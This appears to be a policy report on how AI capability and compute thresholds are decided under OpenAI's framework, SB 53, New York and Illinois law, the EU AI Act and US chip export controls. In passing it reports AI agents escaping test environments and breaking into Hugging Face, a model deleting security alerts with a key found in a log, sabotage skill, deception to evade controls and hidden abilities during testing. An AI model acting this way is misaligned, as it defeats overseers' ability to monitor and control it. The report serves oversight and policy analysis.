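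OpenAI's reading is based on the purpose of the safeguards, which is to address a risk that the framework describes as arising when a model has both capabilities. The third row can also be read this way, because it is a response to long-range autonomy and the framework calls such responses "potential".

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, was less generous to OpenAI and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

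OpenAI could cite a lack of autonomy under either reading, but the two readings require different procedures. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have to make that argument in a written report, support it with tests of autonomy, and have its Safety Advisory Group judge whether the case was good enough. On OpenAI's reading, it has to produce such a report only if it first finds that the model has long-range autonomy.

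The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead published its clarification with the model, having written the rule, identified the ambiguity, and resolved it in its own favour.

### A different standard of proof for autonomy

OpenAI resolved its doubts about hacking in favour of caution, but did the opposite with autonomy. Its system card said it did "not yet have evidence" that the model possessed the long-range autonomy such a scenario would require. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. If it had applied the standard it used for hacking, it would have had to ask whether it could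 rule autonomy out.

That would have been difficult. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

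The two definitions also overlap. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model can automate whole cyberattacks, and a model that can do that comes close to meeting OpenAI's own definition of long-range autonomy.

Some test results suggested that the risk from GPT-5.3-Codex was limited. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. Apollo Research found that it rarely deceived people covertly, although it was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. The disputed safeguards are meant to contain this kind of skill, but the model had been told to attack a simulated network. The risk that it would do something similar inside OpenAI on its own initiative was probably low.

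A low risk can still be high enough to justify a safeguard. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the model was truly High for cyberattack and, if it was, a 20% chance that it also had long-range autonomy. The chance of both would be 10% (0.5 × 0.2). If the cutoff for applying safeguards was 5%, OpenAI should still have applied them. Adding a second condition makes a crossing less likely, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

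Without an agreed test for the second condition, the answer depends on the decision-maker's assumptions. OpenAI assumed that the model lacked autonomy, and it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard. The attack lasted about two and a half days, which makes it much harder to argue that the models involved lacked long-range autonomy. However, they were later, experimental models, so the attack does not settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

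### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework has to describe how the company approaches a list of subjects, including:

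- defining and assessing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and security information, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

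Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries, and legislators removed such assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The safeguard in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned internal use, and outsiders could argue about it because OpenAI discussed it in the system card. If a company wrote less, outsiders could have little to examine. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and in such a case they might be the only people able to warn of one.

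The Attorney General enforces the law by bringing civil actions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. It applies when a company fails to comply with its own framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms. For the smallest company with that duty, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the threat of a public lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does, unless a court counts many violations.

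### What SB 53 leaves to the company

The law requires a company to describe how it sets capability thresholds, how it tests for them and who decides whether one has been crossed, and then to do what it described. It does not prescribe any of these itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a low floor and described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

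California's SB 53 does define the harm that the thresholds should address. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without posing a risk of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. Critics have reason to ask how OpenAI handles the risks in between, but the law doesn't set a separate threshold that they could enforce.

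SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review every year which models and developers the law should cover, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The law has no similar requirement for capability thresholds, where verification is much harder.

If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had gone to court, SB 53 would have helped with one half of it, the question of whether the safeguard required one finding or two. Judges are used to interpreting documents, but OpenAI could not be sure that a court would accept its clarification. The law's good-faith exception covers only statements, which must also have been reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still have failed to comply with it.

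Another open question is whether OpenAI's note clarified the framework or changed it. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The company instead promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions.

A court would have had more trouble deciding the other half, whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's framework leaves capability findings to the "holistic judgment" of its staff. The state could show that they skipped a step or ignored a test result, but if they had followed the procedure and judged badly, it is unclear which part of the framework they would have broken. SB 53 therefore gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break.

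### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of this design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The statutory thresholds determine which companies and models the laws cover, but the companies still set the capability thresholds.

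The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Faster reporting helps after an incident, but it does not change who decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

Illinois goes further. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on documents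 that developers write about themselves to having someone else verify them.

The auditor verifies compliance. Latham & Watkins calls the reviews "compliance audits", and Freeman Mathis & Gary, writing before the governor signed the bill, described their purpose as verifying that developers comply with their own frameworks. By these descriptions, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, gave the results to the right people and applied the safeguards that its finding required. Neither description suggests that the auditor can replace the company's finding with a different one.

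In practice, an auditor could not always separate whether a company followed its procedure from whether its conclusion was right. In its framework, OpenAI promises tests that approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model. An auditor checking that promise would have to judge whether the testing was good enough, and if the auditor decided it was not, that would undermine any finding that the model was below a threshold. If a framework made a fixed test score decisive, checking compliance would amount to checking the finding. An auditor has less to check when a company leaves the decision to expert judgment.

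An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would also have had to choose a reading of the framework before deciding whether OpenAI had complied with it. Under the Midas Project's reading, the auditor would have checked for a report on misalignment safeguards. Under OpenAI's reading, the auditor would have checked for a finding on autonomy and found one based on proxy tests and staff opinions. Whether OpenAI had breached the framework would then depend on how much evidence such a finding requires, which the framework does not specify.

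A critical audit might come many months after a release. It could push a company to do better next time, but it would not stop the company from releasing a model based on a doubtful finding.

### California sues on other grounds

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances. Both are older and more general than SB 53, which the caption does not cite. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state's main allegations do not depend on such a breach.

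The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also accuses the company of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of the duty in SB 53. But the state cites this alleged failure as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. To prove that, it has to compare what OpenAI told people with what it did, but it does not have to prove that any model was High or Critical.

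According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

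General law is better suited than SB 53 to a case about an attack that has already happened. SB 53 requires policies and reporting but, as Latham & Watkins observed, does not make developers liable for the harm that follows. Even its duty to report incidents might not have covered the break-in. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it had.

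The state is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas a single violation of SB 53 can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost the company far more than the fines.

OpenAI's threshold findings could still matter as evidence. The state has to persuade a court that the company knew its models were dangerous, and OpenAI's public statement that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack would help. OpenAI made that statement as a precaution, when it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold.

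## Laws that count training compute: the EU AI Act and controls on model exports

California, New York and Illinois let AI companies define the capability thresholds in their own frameworks. The EU's AI Act starts from the amount of compute used in training, which a company can calculate itself, usually before it trains the model. If training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

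### The presumption and how to rebut it

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, such a model belongs to the stricter systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying that definition directly would mean comparing every new model with the best ones. The Act avoids this by presuming that a model trained with a large enough amount of compute has high-impact capabilities, unless the provider shows otherwise.

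Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. The notice can therefore be due before training starts. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission reasons that companies allocate computing power in advance and so expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because later training can bring the model up to the threshold.

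A provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. The provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It bears the burden of proof and must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing.

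The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex has no formula for combining the criteria, so the Commission has to make the kind of judgment that the compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

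A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* dates the experts' appointment to June 2026, about ten months after the Commission became able to designate models in August 2025.

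A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

The date on which the extra duties begin depends on how the model came to be classified:

| What happens | When the duties begin or end |
|---|---|
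| The provider notifies the Commission and accepts the classification | They begin when the model meets the condition |
| The provider contests the classification and loses | They begin at that same moment, because contesting suspends nothing |
| The provider contests the classification and wins | They end when the Commission informs the provider |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | They begin, retroactively, when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine |
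| The Commission designates the model under Annex XIII | They begin when the Commission informs the provider |

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold therefore gains nothing by prolonging a dispute, but a provider with a powerful model below it does gain from delay, because under Annex XIII its duties don't begin until the Commission acts. Under OpenAI's framework, the duty to halt development begins with a finding that OpenAI itself makes.

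Such a provider may not have to tell the Commission about the model either. In principle, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the stricter class however little compute was used to train it. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only the amount of training compute triggers the duty to notify. A company could therefore train an exceptionally efficient model, see from its own tests that it rivals the best in the world, and still not have to notify the Commission.

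### Counting the operations

As a rule, the Commission wants providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the main training run. A provider can use either of two methods. One works from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time they run in seconds, *H* the peak number of operations each can perform per second, and *U* the share of that peak they actually achieve. The other method works from the model's design. For many large language models, a good approximation is

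*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At approximately 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

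Suppose one trillion of those tokens were synthetic. The company had an earlier model of the same size write ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so writing all ten trillion took 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the company counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
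| Training, plus writing the synthetic text it kept | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Training, plus writing all the synthetic text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The guidelines require the last of these counts, because the company could not have selected the best text without generating the rest. But they exempt synthetic data that is publicly accessible. If the company published the data, it could apparently go back to the count of 9.0 × 10^24 and would not have to notify anyone, although the model would be the same.

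The hardware method can be just as sensitive. If the company used 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 2.59 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of peak, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but at 35% it falls below, to 9.1 × 10^24. Chips often repeat some calculations to save memory, and the guidelines let providers exclude this repeated work. That alone could account for the difference between 40% and 35%.

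Providers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in their own best judgment. If a provider estimates 9.0 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The guidelines tell providers to notify if the estimated value meets the threshold, so uncertainty about the count favours the company. Anthropic's old rule on biological weapons did the opposite, treating a model as over the threshold unless the company could show that it wasn't.

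The formula with the 6 is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters per token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion per token, putting 400 billion into the formula would overstate its compute tenfold.

Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't find out how much compute the original used, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

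### What counting is good for

These disputes over how to count compute matter only for models near the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is fifty times over the EU's threshold of 10^25, and would exceed it under any counting method. Estimates of capability can differ by much more, and there is no agreed way to reconcile them.

Counting training compute is also easy and can be done early. OpenAI learned what Astra could do to a browser only after it had a working model, but it could have estimated the training compute months earlier. A model can also hide an ability during testing, but this doesn't affect the compute count.

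But the developer can misreport the figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Compute is probably easier to verify than test results, since large training runs leave traces such as chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills. But an inspector would need access to the company's records to tell one training run from another.

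A more serious weakness is that compute only loosely indicates what a model can do. The Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy". Anthropic gives an example of a normal year in which better algorithms make computing power three times as effective. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold.

A developer can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The guidelines do not count the compute used to train the large model, although much of the small model's ability comes from the large one. A model's abilities can also grow after training without changing the compute count, as they did when Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a better scaffold.

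The threshold can also cover models that lack high-impact capabilities. Those capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises every year while the threshold stays at 10^25. More models will exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced, and their providers will have an increasingly strong case for an exception. The Commission can raise the threshold or add benchmarks by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. If it does neither, it may end up judging capabilities case by case.

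Many false alarms would still be tolerable, because crossing the threshold obliges a company to evaluate its model and manage the risks but does not by itself block a release. That supports using 10^25 operations to choose which companies must look for danger. The threshold does not catch capable models that fall below it, so the EU relies on the Commission and its panel to notice them.

### What the code leaves to the company

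Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, counting its training compute stops being useful. GPT-6 Astra and a much weaker model could both be over 10^25 FLOP, and nobody could tell from that which of them can break into a hardened browser. Somebody has to set capability thresholds and test whether models have crossed them, and under the EU's code of practice that is largely the provider.

The code is voluntary, but it is the main way for a company to show that it complies. Its safety chapter requires providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each provider writes its own framework, sets its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and decides whether its model meets them before going ahead. It must report its reasoning to the AI Office.

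The code does require some clarity about who decides. Under its Commitment 8, a provider must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describe the arrangement in its framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties and includes a detailed checklist, because providers needed more guidance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, which may help them judge better, although they still work inside the company.

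Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms companies partly define. A company chooses what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose these as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy could expose decisions such as Anthropic's to let employees choose "unlikely" for any chance below 50%, but it would not resolve disagreements about whether they were reasonable.

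The AI Office has more power than California does under SB 53, though. It can test a model itself instead of accepting the company's finding, and the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk.

### The first months of enforcement

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff, which seems few for checking the work of companies that employ thousands.

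The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the office must already have had a view of which companies were in that class. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), an article on a German trade site, reports more than 30 recipients, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office.

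In September a spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The same month, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some written by the scientific panel, about models that had escaped their test environments.

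KIberblick's timeline of the first six weeks contains no designation and no contested classification. This is unsurprising, because the best-known models are so far above the compute threshold that their providers have little to contest. The procedure for exceptions will matter more for companies closer to the threshold, such as one that has trained an unremarkable model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, so outsiders should eventually see which models it has classified.

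The most important legal dispute so far is whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require risk assessment throughout, which supports covering the test phase of a model that the company later releases. An experimental model that the company never intends to release is harder to bring under the Act, however much compute it used, even though it may be the company's most capable model.

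The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models have not changed. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

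### The American rule on model weights

The United States briefly applied a compute threshold to model exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which restricted chip exports and required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more, ten times the EU's threshold. The weights are the values a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. The rule made an exception for companies based in the United States or in a group of closely allied countries.

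As with other American export controls, the exporter would have classified its own product. Classifying a model by its training compute would have been easier than deciding whether it can help to make a weapon, though companies near the threshold would have faced the same questions about which compute to count.

The rule did not apply to published model weights. A licence requirement can do little about a file that anyone can download, but the exemption also let developers avoid the control by publishing the weights. EU law is stricter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of open-source models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission.

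The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Companies therefore had to classify models under the rule only briefly, if at all.

A later American measure targeted particular models. KIberblick cites the June 2026 blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example of how quickly European developers can lose access to a model. When a government blocks a model by name, it makes the determination itself, so the exporter doesn't have to classify the model. This is quick and can account for the model's capabilities, but a company cannot predict the decision from its training records the way it could under a compute threshold.

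### China's draft export list

China's export catalogue already restricts some AI technologies, and a draft of October 2026 covers models and agents. Under the existing rules, the exporter checks its own technology against the catalogue and applies for a licence if it finds a match. Commerce officials then decide on the application together with science and technology officials.

If the final list works the same way, a Chinese AI company would first classify its own model, and the state would make the final decision. But officials would receive an application only if the company had concluded that its model was on the list.

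## Nvidia's chips and American export control

American law also leaves the first decision about an AI chip to the company that wants to export it. The company multiplies two figures from the chip's data sheet and compares the result with a published limit. The arithmetic has caused little dispute. But in April 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, although the chip was below the limits. Eight months later it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which scores more than three times the main limit.

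### Who classifies a chip

Exporters normally classify their own products against the Commerce Department's control list. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains in *Classify your item* that exporters can also ask the manufacturer or request an official classification.

A company that asks the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a product must supply the specifications and either recommend a classification, with reasons, or explain why it could not decide on one. The Bureau's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives officials 14 days to answer. An exporter can also request an advisory opinion on whether a particular sale needs a licence and is likely to get one, which takes up to 30 days. The Bureau warns that a favourable opinion does not oblige it to grant the licence later.

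Chip exporters can ask a government office whether a chip is over the threshold, but an American AI company that is unsure whether its model has reached a capability threshold has no such office to ask. Exporters can also ship on their own judgment, but they are liable if they get it wrong. The government can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, and wilful violations are crimes. The civil penalty for each violation can be up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

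### Seagate's $300 million mistake

In August 2020 the United States extended its controls to certain foreign-made products sold to the Chinese company Huawei, if making them depended on American technology or equipment. Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its hard drives. By September 2021 it had sold Huawei and its affiliates more than 7 million of them, which the government counted as 429 violations, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023). Seagate settled in April 2023 for $300 million, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history in *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

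The government argued that Seagate had considered only the last stage of its manufacturing process when it should have considered all of it. Seagate's chief executive said the company had believed it was complying, techyes reported, but Seagate admitted the conduct described in the charges, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Civil Penalty Related to Exports to Huawei* (2023). The mistake was therefore in interpreting a rule, not in measuring a hard drive.

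Seagate's competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, which gave Seagate some warning but also a reason to ignore it, since their withdrawal left Seagate with more of the market. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty* notes that the Bureau estimated the penalty at more than double Seagate's profits from the sales. If a penalty is exactly double the profit, a company that deliberately breaks the rule still profits on average when its chance of getting caught is below one half. Seagate also had to accept several years of audits and a suspended order that could bar it from exporting if it broke the settlement's terms, and these conditions may deter more than the fine.

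### When departments disagree about a licence

A chip over the limit can still go abroad if the government licenses the sale. The Bureau shares applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and if they disagree, a 1995 executive order provides a series of appeals.

| Who decides | Members | How |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Officials from the four departments | The chair, from Commerce, decides after hearing the others |
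| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote |
| The President | | Alone |

A department that objects to a decision has five days to appeal to the next level. The departments must settle an application or send it to the President within 90 days, not counting some delays, such as waiting for information from the exporter.

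This procedure gives the Defense Department a real chance to stop a sale that Commerce favours, but it only settles whether to grant a licence, not whether the chip is over the threshold. The exporter has no seat on any of these bodies, and neither does the public, because American law keeps licensing information confidential by default.

### The formulas

For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

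TPP = *T* × *b*

Here *T* is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the length makes the results comparable, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The rule excludes the gain from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia often includes that gain in its advertised figures, which doubles them.

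The second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes:

Performance density = TPP ÷ *A*

Density is there to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with large numbers of smaller chips.

Under the rule of October 2022, the government controlled a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this a year later. Under the new limits, a chip for data centres came under control if it met any one of these conditions:

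- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

A chip that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as a gaming card, came under control only if its TPP reached 4,800.

Nvidia's published specifications give the following results. The calculation assumes that the H20 has the same chip area as the H100, 814 square millimetres.

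| Chip | *T* × *b* | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Under | Under |
| RTX 4090 | 660.5 × 8 | 5,284 | 64 | 8.7 | Under | Over |
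| RTX 4090D | 588.5 × 8 | 4,708 | 64 | 7.7 | Under | Under |

### Chips made to fit the limits

The 2022 limits narrowly covered the A100, which was 4% over the TPP limit and exactly at the limit for link speed. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculates just as fast but has a slower link, and modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The slower link matters when thousands of chips train a model together, but for about a year customers in China could still buy chips with the H100's full processing power. The 2023 rule ended this by dropping the link-speed condition.

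Nvidia then cut the processing power instead, and could restore the fast link because the new rule no longer counted it. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. Its density is 2.9; at 3.2, the chip would have been controlled even with that TPP.

The RTX 4090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, is 2% below the limit of 4,800. Its density would put it well over the limits if it were a data-centre chip. Although the rule is mostly numerical, the card's status therefore depends partly on a judgment about what Nvidia designed and marketed it for. Buyers can still put gaming cards in servers, whatever their intended use.

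None of this was illegal, because a published limit allows companies to sell whatever is below it. The government could have chosen lower limits if it wanted to stop chips like the H20. But the company gains from any delay, because it can keep selling while officials work out how to change the rule. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to make it useful for AI, she would control it "the very next day". The H20 needed no export licence for another sixteen months.

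### The H20 letter

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, which matters most for training. The speed at which a trained model generates an answer is often limited by how fast the chip can read from memory, because it has to read the model's weights again for every token. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with the H100's 3,350. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user (4,000 ÷ 70), and an H100 about 48. The limits did not take memory speed into account, so a chip that was far weaker under the formula could be better at one of the main uses of AI.

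The Bureau could act on this without rewriting the limits. Under the export regulations, it can inform a company that a product needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use it for a restricted purpose, such as a supercomputer in China. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation and binds only the companies that receive it. The government had used the same power in August 2022 to stop sales of the A100 and H100, six weeks before it published its first limits.

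On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies based there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. The public learned these details from Nvidia, which had to inform its investors. In the filing quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*, Nvidia reported only one reason from the government, the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

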